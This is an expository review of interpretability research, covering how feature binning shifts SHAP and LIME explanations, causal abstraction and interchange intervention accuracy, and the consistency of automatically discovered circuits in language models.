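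Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) show in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* how a lender could exploit the way ages are grouped. In their invented example, a model wrongly rejects a loan application from Ann, who is 30. In the lender's data 30 is unusually young, so age appears to be an important reason for the rejection. If the lender recodes ages as "below 50" and "50 and above", Ann's value becomes common and age appears less important.

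The same thing happened with real census data from Virginia and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature. After Hwang and colleagues sorted ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its range, age fell to fifth place, even though the classifier was the same.

In a broader set of experiments, the classifier was retrained on each version of the data. Age moved by up to 20 places in the ranking for some people, and where it had ranked first, it often dropped by three to five. Retraining makes these figures harder to interpret, because a model trained only on coarse ages may well rely on age less, so the new rankings could reflect a real change in the model.

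Hwang and colleagues also simulated a dishonest vendor who uses an optimisation algorithm to choose age ranges that hide the importance of age from an auditor. As a safeguard, the explanations had to remain about as accurate as with ranges of equal width, where accuracy means that the scores still add up to the original decision. With two age ranges, the explanations met this requirement for 89 per cent of people, and with six they met it for 95 per cent. The safeguard offers little protection, though, because it tests only the total, and the vendor aims to move importance from one feature to another.

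Merging categories had an even stronger effect. In data on public health insurance, the importance of race fell almost to zero when White and Black people shared one category and everyone else the other. The explanations still matched 98 per cent of decisions. An explanation that uses these categories cannot show that a model treats White and Black people differently. Hwang and colleagues describe the classifier as fixed in these simulated attacks, but in their formal definition it is trained on the recoded data. This leaves some doubt about how much of the effect came from the explanation alone.

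### A frozen classifier and a noise floor

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, removed this doubt by freezing the classifier and checking afterwards that none of its parameters had changed. The classifier was a random forest of 200 decision trees, trained on older US census data to predict income from 12 features. Patel sorted ages into 3, 5 or 10 ranges, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its range. Patel then used LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples combinations of features, to explain the same 120 predictions under every condition.

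Patel first worked out what a SHAP explanation with binned ages is an explanation of. Let f be the classifier, x a person, B the background group and q the step that replaces an age with its midpoint. Then

KernelSHAP(f after q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

KernelSHAP builds artificial people by taking some features from x and the rest from someone in B. Since q changes only the age, rounding the age before or after combining the features gives the same result. Explaining the model with binned ages is therefore the same as explaining the original model's output after rounding the ages in both x and B. In a numerical check on 12 people, the two sets of attributions were identical.

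This does not hold for LIME. In Patel's set-up, LIME generates artificial people with exact ages and fits a straight line to the model's outputs, which now change with age in steps. A line fitted across several steps tends to smooth them out.

KernelSHAP and LIME both rely on random sampling, so rerunning either one on the same model and data with a different random seed changes the explanation. Patel measured the size of this change as a noise floor. The score for age changed by a median of 0.00036 with KernelSHAP and 0.00226 with LIME. The table shows the effect of binning as a multiple of these figures.

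| Age ranges | KernelSHAP: change ÷ noise | LIME: change ÷ noise | Predicted classes that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

The effect of binning was larger than the noise in all six conditions with KernelSHAP, but clearly larger in only one or two with LIME. Someone comparing two single runs of LIME therefore usually couldn't tell the effect of binning from chance. Binning may still have affected LIME, because Patel used the same random draws before and after binning, which makes small effects visible, whereas the noise floor compares different draws.

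LIME's weaker response does not make it the more trustworthy method. It was the noisier of the two, and Patel suggests several reasons for the weaker response. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so any change in the prediction must appear in the scores. LIME can absorb such a change in the constant term of its linear formula. The weaker response could also come from LIME smoothing out steps in the predictions, or from noise hiding a real effect, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

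The predictions hardly changed. At most 5.8 per cent of people changed predicted class, and the area under the ROC curve never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 for exact ages. Yet for 45 to 94 per cent of people, depending on the condition, the predicted class stayed the same while the SHAP score of age changed by more than it would in 95 per cent of reruns. Checking that a model still performs well after binning is therefore a poor test of whether its explanations have changed.

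Rankings of the features were much more stable than the scores. The median rank correlation before and after binning was at least 0.979, and in the typical case the three most important features remained the same. This seems to contradict the fall from first to fifth place in Hwang and colleagues' example. Part of the reason is that they picked out one person, and used another model and other data. But a rank correlation over 12 features is also a forgiving measure. If one feature drops two places and the two below it each move up one, the correlation is

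1 − 6 · (2² + 1² + 1²) / (12 · (12² − 1)) = 0.979

If a feature dropped from first to fifth place, the correlation over all the features would still be 0.93. In Patel's coarsest condition, with three ranges of equal width, age moved by at least one place in the SHAP ranking for 80 per cent of people. That would matter to an auditor asking specifically about age, but the correlation would barely reflect it.

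Patel's numbers come from one feature, one dataset and one type of model, and may well differ elsewhere. Measuring the noise floor is useful far more generally, since it takes only a few extra runs. Without it, most of the LIME results would have looked like effects of binning.

### Errors of explanation or answers to changed questions

All of these scores are calculated correctly. Naudot and colleagues argue that changing the groups produces a different game, so scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. On this view, the scores of 1/3 and 1/2 for "marathon" are both correct, each for its own game.

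This defence is sound, but as with leave-one-out, the scores for single words do not determine the scores for phrases. In the model (n + y + m)/3, each word also has a Shapley value of 1/3, but the words do not interact, so merging "New" and "York" gives 2/3, the sum of their scores. Someone who has only the three word scores cannot tell whether the merged score should be 1/2 or 2/3.

The full list of interactions can be converted to a coarser resolution. The interaction between two merged units is the sum of all the original interactions that involve members of both units and nothing else, and the same rule applies to any number of units. The Shapley values at every resolution can then be calculated from the interactions. But the list, like the list of outputs for all combinations of words, roughly doubles in length with each additional word. Zheng and colleagues restricted their language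 experiments to ten words per sentence. They cite evidence that most interactions in trained networks are close to zero, which would make a short list nearly sufficient.

A short list could also provide an error bound. When an analyst merges a group, an interaction changes the group's score only if it has at least two members inside the group and at least one outside, and the change is always smaller than the interaction's magnitude. If the magnitudes of all such interactions add up to 0.05, the merged score and the sum of the separate scores differ by less than 0.05, and the analyst can use either. In the toy model the magnitudes add up to 1, which is too large a bound to be reassuring, and the actual difference is 1/6.

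Binning also changes what is being explained, but this is easier to overlook because the columns keep their names. By Patel's identity, the binned explanation is exact for someone whose age is the midpoint of the range. How well it describes the real person depends on how much the model's behaviour varies within the range, which the explanation doesn't show. Patel recommends recording such preprocessing choices with the explanation. In Ann's case, the lender's model received the number 30, so an explanation computed for "below 50" describes a decision the model never made.

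## Causal abstraction as the test of a coarser model

Attribution scores rate the inputs to a decision but leave out the steps in between. A claim about those steps, such as that the toy model first detects "New York" and then checks for a marathon, is itself a coarser model with fewer parts than the network. Under causal abstraction, this coarse model describes the network correctly only if it predicts what happens when a researcher changes something inside the network.

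### Causal models and the commuting condition

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes the variable's value from other variables. Running the model means computing every value in order. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant, so the variable keeps a chosen value regardless of the values of its causes. A neural network is a causal model with one variable for each activation, and zero ablation is an intervention.

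Let L be the network and H the coarse model. Comparing them takes two maps. The state map τ converts a full list of L's values into a list of H's values, and ω converts interventions on L into interventions on H. H is a causal abstraction of L if

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, someone intervenes in the network and then coarse-grains the result. On the right, they coarse-grain the intervention and then run the coarse model. If both routes always lead to the same state, the operations commute. This is the translation requirement as it applies to interventions.

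In a constructive abstraction, every coarse variable has its own group of activations, and no activation belongs to two groups. A separate map computes each coarse value from its group. These maps determine the intervention map, because setting a whole group of activations corresponds to setting its coarse variable. Setting only part of a group doesn't correspond to any intervention on the coarse model. Some activations may belong to no group, which amounts to claiming that they don't matter.

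Geiger and colleagues give an example based on their circuit with four binary inputs, in which B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal. In a network that computes the same thing, two hidden units have the values max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). These values are equal only if x₁ = x₂, so the map sets B₁ to 1 if the units are equal and to 0 otherwise, which discards which input is larger and by how much.

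### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, using two hidden units:

h₁ = x + y, h₂ = z, output = h₁ + h₂

The coarse model has a variable S for the sum of the first two numbers, and its output is S + z. The state map reads S from h₁.

An interchange intervention tests this by running the model on a base input while setting one variable to the value it takes on a source input. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), S is 9 on the source and z is 3 on the base, so the coarse model predicts 9 + 3 = 12. Replacing h₁ in the network with its value on the source also gives 9 + 3 = 12.

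One such success proves little. Consider a second network that adds the last two numbers first:

h₁ = x, h₂ = y + z, output = h₁ + h₂

The claim that h₂ is S is false, but it can pass the test. On the source, h₂ is 11, so swapping it in gives 1 + 11 = 12, which the coarse model also predicts. The outputs match because each number in the source is 3 larger than in the base. If the source is (4, 5, 9), the coarse model still predicts 12, but the second network outputs 15.

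Researchers therefore run many trials and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = trials in which the network's output matches the coarse model's prediction / all trials

The first network scores 100 per cent. In the second, the outputs match only if x and z change by the same amount from base to source, which happens in 6.7 per cent of trials with random digits from 0 to 9. But if every source were made by adding a constant to each number in the base, the false claim would also score 100 per cent. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the inputs.

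### Approximate abstraction

Real networks rarely satisfy the commuting condition exactly. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, describe a general way to measure how far they miss it. For each intervention, the error is the distance D between the two sides of the condition:

error(i) = D(Run(H with ω(i)), τ(Run(L with i)))

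Some researchers then take the largest error over all interventions, as required for bounded error, and others take the average. Suppose h₁ in the first adding network cannot represent a value above 17, so 9 + 9 comes out as 17. With random digits, the average error is 0.01 and IIA is 99 per cent, but the largest error is 1.

IIA also checks only the final output. Méloux and colleagues point out that even a perfect score does not certify causal abstraction in general, because intermediate variables may break the condition. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) make a narrower claim in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, that a perfect score establishes that the coarse model is faithful to the network's behaviour under the interventions the researchers performed.

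### Variables spread over several neurons

A network can use a variable without giving it any neurons of its own. Here is a third network that adds three numbers, where S is again short for x + y:

h₁ = 2S − z, h₂ = S + 2z, output = (h₁ + 3h₂) / 5

The output is still S + z, but neither hidden unit contains S alone. Since S = (2h₁ + h₂)/5 and z = (2h₂ − h₁)/5, we can convert the activations into S and z, replace S, and convert back. This conversion is a rotation plus a change of scale. The table shows the results for base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6).

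| Value swapped | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| h₁ | 12 | 9 | 7.8 |
| h₂ | 3 | 21 | 13.2 |
| S | 15 | 15 | 12 |

Only swapping S gives the predicted 12. Someone who tested only single neurons would have concluded that the network does not compute x + y as an intermediate step.

In practice nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from 2023, learns it by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the rotation until swaps produce the outputs that the coarse model predicts. Geiger and colleagues describe its use on a network that compares two pairs of objects and outputs whether both pairs match or both differ. Researchers could not find the coarse variables in any set of neurons, but they found them after rotating a hidden layer.

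DAS extends causal abstraction to far more networks, but it weakens the test. The method trains the rotation to make swaps succeed, so a high IIA may reflect that training as well as the network.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that swaps along a direction could create "interpretability illusions", in which neurons that normally play no part in a computation start to affect the output. Their example, as Wu and colleagues restate it, is a network that copies a number x:

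h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always zero on normal inputs, so h₃ alone determines the output. Suppose an intervention replaces the sum h₁ + h₂ with its value from the source input while keeping the difference h₁ − h₂ fixed. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the sum becomes 5 and the difference stays 1, so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source. A researcher might conclude that h₁ and h₂ together carry the number, although neither affects the output on normal inputs.

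To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that doesn't affect the next layer and a part that does. They suspected an illusion if swapping only the second part had a much smaller effect than swapping along the whole direction. Wu and colleagues replied by applying this test to h₃, the unit that carries the number. Swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping only the part that affects the next layer changes it from 1 to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

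Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from real models. In an experiment on indirect object identification, Makelov and colleagues had searched GPT-2 for a direction that stored the position of a name. The directions they found in the MLP layers had an IIA of at most 4.2 per cent, whereas GPT-2 solved 91.6 per cent of the sentences. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a different measure, based on changes in the logits. Wu and colleagues interpreted the low IIA as a failure to find any relevant structure, and contrasted it with values of around 85 per cent in their own work on another language model.

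Wu and colleagues showed that the test was unreliable, but the worry behind it remains. They regard the so-called illusions as facts about how networks represent information. In the copying network, though, the suspicious swap sets h₂ to 2, a value it never has on any input. This swap controls the output in a different way from how the network copies a number. Swapping h₃ at least leaves every unit at a value it has on some input. Despite the disagreement, Geiger co-authored the 2024 version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

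### Maps that can align almost anything

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that the map must be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, as judged by interchange interventions, under five assumptions:

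- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some setting of its activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second adding network violates the second assumption. Its hidden units are 1 and 5 for both (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2), but S is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second, so no map can recover S from the hidden units. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly satisfy this assumption, if one ignores rounding.

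The assumptions explain the result. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do with it. If every output is reachable from the layer, the map can also set the activations so that the rest of the network produces that answer. The map itself then carries out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, since the map needs perfect information about the network.

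The theorem establishes only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. They began with a three-layer network trained to compare two pairs of objects. With rotations as the maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the comparisons. With a flexible non-linear map, itself a ten-layer neural network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map achieved over 80 per cent IIA even on a network with random weights.

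They then tested indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their coarse model has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet the non-linear maps reached 100 per cent IIA on untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they do not solve the task, so the only evidence for this result is experimental.

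The maps did not always reach a high IIA. With one proposed algorithm for comparing pairs, which first copies the whole first object, IIA stayed at about 50 per cent for every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for this algorithm. The maps for indirect object identification also had a low IIA when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences.

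### Reasons to restrict the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. They hold that a network satisfying the definition does implement the algorithm, because the map lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains something. People usually want an explanation to predict behaviour on untried inputs or after further training. If a child compares shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches, we would expect the child to be able to compare arrows too. A map fitted to one set of inputs does not support this kind of prediction.

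Linear maps have done better in this respect. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether language models would solve altered versions of a task. An altered version might ask whether a price in Turkish lira, instead of Canadian dollars, lies between two numbers.

Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues found the non-linear maps strikingly hard to learn. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but hardly of the other experiments, where the maps succeeded even on untrained networks.

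The results on untrained models give a practical reason to restrict the maps. An untrained model has not learned to compute anything, so if a type of map scores 100 per cent on it, the same score on a trained model is no evidence that the model learned the algorithm. Linear maps did much better on this check. For the largest Pythia model, their IIA rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout.

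However, this does not prove that linear maps are the right ones. Sutter and colleagues note that IIA with linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so these maps may also learn part of the task. Some small networks store information non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the size of an activation pattern encoded a symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable in this way, but a search restricted to linear maps would probably miss one. Anyone reporting an IIA should at least give the type of map, its score on an untrained copy of the network, and its score on inputs unlike those the map was trained on.

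### Metrics tested on systems with known explanations

Nobody has a certified correct explanation of a real network to check a metric against. Méloux and colleagues therefore collected ten simulated systems whose coarse descriptions are well established. In one, particles bounce around a container and the coarse model is a gas law. Another is the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, simulated transistor by transistor and described in terms of logic gates. They also constructed wrong explanations for each system and tested whether more than thirty metrics could distinguish these from the correct ones. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best, while those based on outputs, statistical similarity or the information in activations were unreliable.

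Six further experiments used subtler mistakes, most of which do not show up in the system's normal behaviour. IIA detected two of the six, while Méloux and colleagues' own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. CAE averages the error defined above over many interventions, including some on parts of the system that the coarse model leaves out. Without the interventions on those parts, it missed two of the six mistakes.

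The adding network shows why the omitted parts matter. If the first version had a third hidden unit, h₃ = max(0, x − 9), which the network added to the output, h₃ would always be zero for digits from 0 to 9. A coarse model that omitted it would therefore have an IIA of 100 per cent. Overwriting h₃ with random values would reveal its influence on the output. Whether the omission is a mistake depends on whether the explanation is supposed to hold for larger numbers.

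In most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong explanation reliably. Rare errors took more. In one series of tests, small transformers ranked the numbers in a list, and the wrong explanation failed only if the first number was the smallest. This happens one time in ℓ for a list of ℓ numbers, and detecting the error with 95 per cent reliability took about 2.5ℓ interventions. At that rate, an error on one input in a million would take about 2.5 million interventions to detect.

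The same researchers designed CAE and the tests, so its success is weaker evidence than it would be on independent tests. Only two of the ten systems have omitted parts, so the extra interventions had nothing to test in the other eight. CAE also takes the map as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out contrived maps like those Sutter and colleagues constructed.

### Inputs on which a hypothesis holds

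An IIA of 78 per cent could mean that the coarse model is slightly wrong everywhere, or right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these cases by treating the inputs as points in a graph. They join two inputs with a line if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs, and then search for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are joined.

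They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate the formula

answer = (p and q) or r

where p, q and r are simple comparisons between symbols. DAS had found a place in the network that seemed to store the answer, with an IIA of about 78 per cent. The graph split the inputs into those where "p and q" is false and those where it is true. This suggests that the place stores only r, which equals the answer whenever "p and q" is false. The arithmetic agrees. If p, q and r are each true half the time, swapping r alone gives the predicted answer in 81 per cent of trials.

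Li and colleagues then added a variable for "p and q" and repeated the procedure, which separated p from q. This let them recover the full formula and distinguish it from "(p or r) and (q or r)", which always gives the same answers by different steps.

They also applied the method to Google's language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model read ten sentences, each about a person filling a container with a drink, and answered questions about them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right sentence by its position in the list. Only 24 per cent of input pairs were interchangeable. The hypothesis held mainly for the first three sentences and the last, and failed for the six in between. On new inputs, a rule that selected those four positions gave an IIA of 90 per cent. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder reached 98 per cent.

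High scores within a group can also be trivial. In the logic task, the answer is always true when "p and q" is true, so swaps within that group succeed whatever the network stores. A test of whether Llama-3.1-8B stores the language of a city separately from its other attributes has a similar problem. The overall IIA was 14.3 per cent, but it was about 98 per cent within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Exchanging the language of two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a swap with no effect would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment method failed to capture language in general.

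### Confidence in an interventional score

Researchers estimate IIA from a limited number of trials, and often look at the results before deciding whether to run more. Stopping when the score looks good biases the estimate upward. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence intervals that stay valid however often researchers check the results. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the score covers. The method then gives a range for the true average over all of them, with a stated confidence such as 95 per cent.

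If a researcher fixes the number of trials in advance, the same kind of bound applies as for attributions estimated by random sampling. For a score between 0 and 1, 738 trials are needed to keep the error to at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. Asiaee's intervals allow for repeated checking and narrow when the results vary little, which often reduces the number of trials needed.

Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits and on smaller versions that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each trial swapped a random selection of the remaining units in both networks and compared their predictions. When each unit had a 50 per cent chance of being swapped, the best small network agreed with the original in 69 per cent of trials, and none could be certified at 90 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, the same small network agreed in 99 per cent of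 trials, and 64 trials were enough to certify at least 90 per cent agreement. The same coarse model can pass or fail depending on how severe the interventions are.

Certification removes only doubts about sampling. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested circuits for indirect object identification by restoring their activations in a corrupted run. A circuit of 3 heads recovered 96.4 per cent of the normal behaviour, and one of 13 heads recovered 97.2 per cent. Both could be certified at 95 per cent, the first after 840 trials and the second after 357. But when circuits of such different sizes score so similarly, the scores are little evidence of which circuit describes the mechanism completely. Asiaee states that the method does not establish whether a metric captures the right causal structure.

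### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

So far someone has always had to propose a coarse model. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an explanation without stating what it is. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

To apply it, they make variants of each network by altering parts that do not contribute to the behaviour, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where similarity means how well a linear map converts one set into the other. If q is the proportion of comparisons that favour the network's own variant, then

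congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|

When two networks share an explanation, the variant should win about half the time, which gives a congruity of 1. If it always wins, congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task and made 100 transformers for each. Transformers with the same algorithm had high congruity. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and the other two count. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The intermediate value of 0.43 is reasonable, because two ways of sorting can be the same algorithm or different ones depending on how finely one describes them.

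For indirect object identification, earlier studies had found one kind of circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. There were exceptions, such as Pythia-160M, which was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium for reasons Sun and Toneva could not explain. The method also uses previously identified circuits to determine which parts of a network it may alter, so any mistake in those circuits carries over into the comparison.

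## Circuits found at different resolutions, on different data and with different settings

Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models using circuits that other researchers had found. Researchers found the first circuits by hand, one experiment at a time. Automated methods have made the search fast enough to repeat, and a repeated search often returns a different circuit for the same behaviour in the same model.

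### How ACDC prunes a network

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC. The user chooses a behaviour, prompts that produce it, and a corrupted version of each prompt that does not. The user also sets the resolution by choosing whether the model's parts are attention heads and MLPs or something finer, such as single neurons, and whether each part counts once overall or once per token position.

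ACDC starts with the full graph of parts and works backwards from the output. At each part, it tests the incoming edges one at a time:

1. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the output now is from that of the full model.
3. If this distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

If G is the full graph and H is what remains of it so far, ACDC removes an edge when

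D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

Here D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the prompts. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete the dates of a war with a year later than the start year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

Each removal changes H, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose the toy model had two identical "New York" detectors, a₁ and a₂, and needed only one of them:

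output = max(0, max(a₁, a₂) + b − 1)

On "New York marathon", removing the edge from a₁ does not change the output, because a₂ is still 1, so ACDC discards that edge. Removing the edge from a₂ would then lower the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tests the edge from a₂ first, it keeps the edge from a₁ instead. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case, but the choice of corrupted prompts mattered much more often.

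### Scoring edges with gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. An edge from part u to part v gets the score

(z′ − z) · g

where z is u's activation on the normal prompt, z′ is its activation on the corrupted one, and g shows how fast the model's loss changes with v's input.

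Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that this fails where the gradient is zero. Suppose the output is min(1, 2z), and z is 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the curve is flat at z = 1, so EAP gives a score of zero. Their method, EAP-IG, applies the idea of integrated gradients to edges. It averages the gradient over m steps between the corrupted and the normal prompt:

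(z′ − z) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_m) / m

They use five steps. If z rises evenly in the example, the gradients are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.8, so EAP-IG estimates a fall of 0.8, but the true fall is 1.

The user then keeps a chosen number of edges with large scores, positive or negative, and drops any part left without incoming or outgoing edges. On a subject-verb agreement task, this last step removed every edge from EAP circuits with a target of 100 or 200 edges.

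### Overlap between circuits

Researchers usually compare two circuits A and B by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 edges have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. The two circuits that ACDC could find in the modified toy model also have an overlap of 0.33, counting only the edges into the output. One has the edges from a₁ and b, and the other has the edges from a₂ and b. They perform exactly the same computation, so a low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that two circuits compute different things.

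Two circuits can have a fairly high overlap without being interchangeable. Hanna and colleagues ran GPT-2 circuits for nine tasks on each other's prompts. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, but a large circuit may be able to perform a small circuit's task when the small circuit can't perform the large one's.

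Overlap also depends on resolution. Circuits for any two of the nine tasks had a component overlap of about 0.25 or more, but the overlap in edges, the connections between components, was often only 0.05 to 0.15.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges work differently. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target, whether the words are rare or common. All the words in a prompt come from one of four bands, based on how often they occur in the model's training data, except in a control condition that mixes the bands in proportion to frequency. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times per condition with fresh prompts each time,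 which produced 75 circuits.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer between bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band. The difference was statistically reliable in every model, but it was at most 0.032, and in the largest model even repeated searches within one band found mostly different circuits. Circuits for rare words were also bigger in the four larger models. Together, these results are weak evidence that the models handle rare and common words by different mechanisms.

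The last column of the table comes from a more direct test. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in all five conditions as a core, and added the edges that appeared in only one band. They then measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others:

transfer = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own band

In the 1.4B model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, while an equal number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Edges that seemed specific to rare words thus helped almost as much with common ones. Under mean ablation, the small advantage on the edges' own band was not significant. Transfer in the 1.4B model was only 66 per cent under this ablation, but the gains are hard to compare because the core alone had almost no accuracy.

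The strict core also understates how much the circuits share. In the 1.4B model it recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy, but edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. If a search can choose between several routes, as with a₁ and a₂, no single route will appear every time. The strict core still contained most of the two-head copying mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had described.

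Repeated searches within a band gave a similar result. In the 1.4B model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges recurred in all three searches. But the circuits' average accuracy on another search's test prompts was within 2 per cent of their average accuracy on their own.

The last test was an interchange intervention on the residual stream at the final position, with the two prompts taken from different bands, and it did not use the circuits. At the best layer it worked at least 94 per cent of the time in all models above 70M, and almost equally often within a band and between bands. It never worked in the first three layers, so the test can fail. But the best layers came late, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model. By then the model has probably already found the target, so the test shows that the model stores the answer in the same form across bands, but is weaker evidence that it computes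 the answer in the same way.

### Edge-level and source-level scores

ACDC selects edges, but most studies test circuits as sets of components. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level tests, in which only the selected edges carry their normal values, from source-level tests, in which all of a component's outgoing edges do if the circuit contains at least one of them. If a head has edges to 50 later components and the circuit includes only one of those edges, the edge-level test keeps one edge and the source-level test keeps all 50.

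The strict core's accuracy in the five models was between 0.12 and 0.62 in the edge-level test, but between 0.51 and 0.99 in the source-level test. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where a badly incomplete circuit looked nearly complete at source level.

This changes the resolution of the test, not of the circuit. Anyone can turn a list of edges into a list of their sources, so the parts of the circuit satisfy the translation requirement, but a score from one level does not apply to the other. A high source-level score is evidence that the listed components are enough if all their connections stay intact, but only weak evidence that the particular edges are right. Miller and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in the IOI circuit.

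### A task with two known mechanisms

Good transfer between bands might also mean that the test cannot detect different mechanisms. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it, and under the other it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers impaired only the copying, and disabling the MLPs there impaired only the memorised answers. The researchers therefore knew, before searching for circuits, that the two rules depended on different components in these six models.

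Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (a transfer of −6 per cent). The test can therefore detect different mechanisms when they are this distinct, but rival mechanisms in a large language model may be harder to separate.

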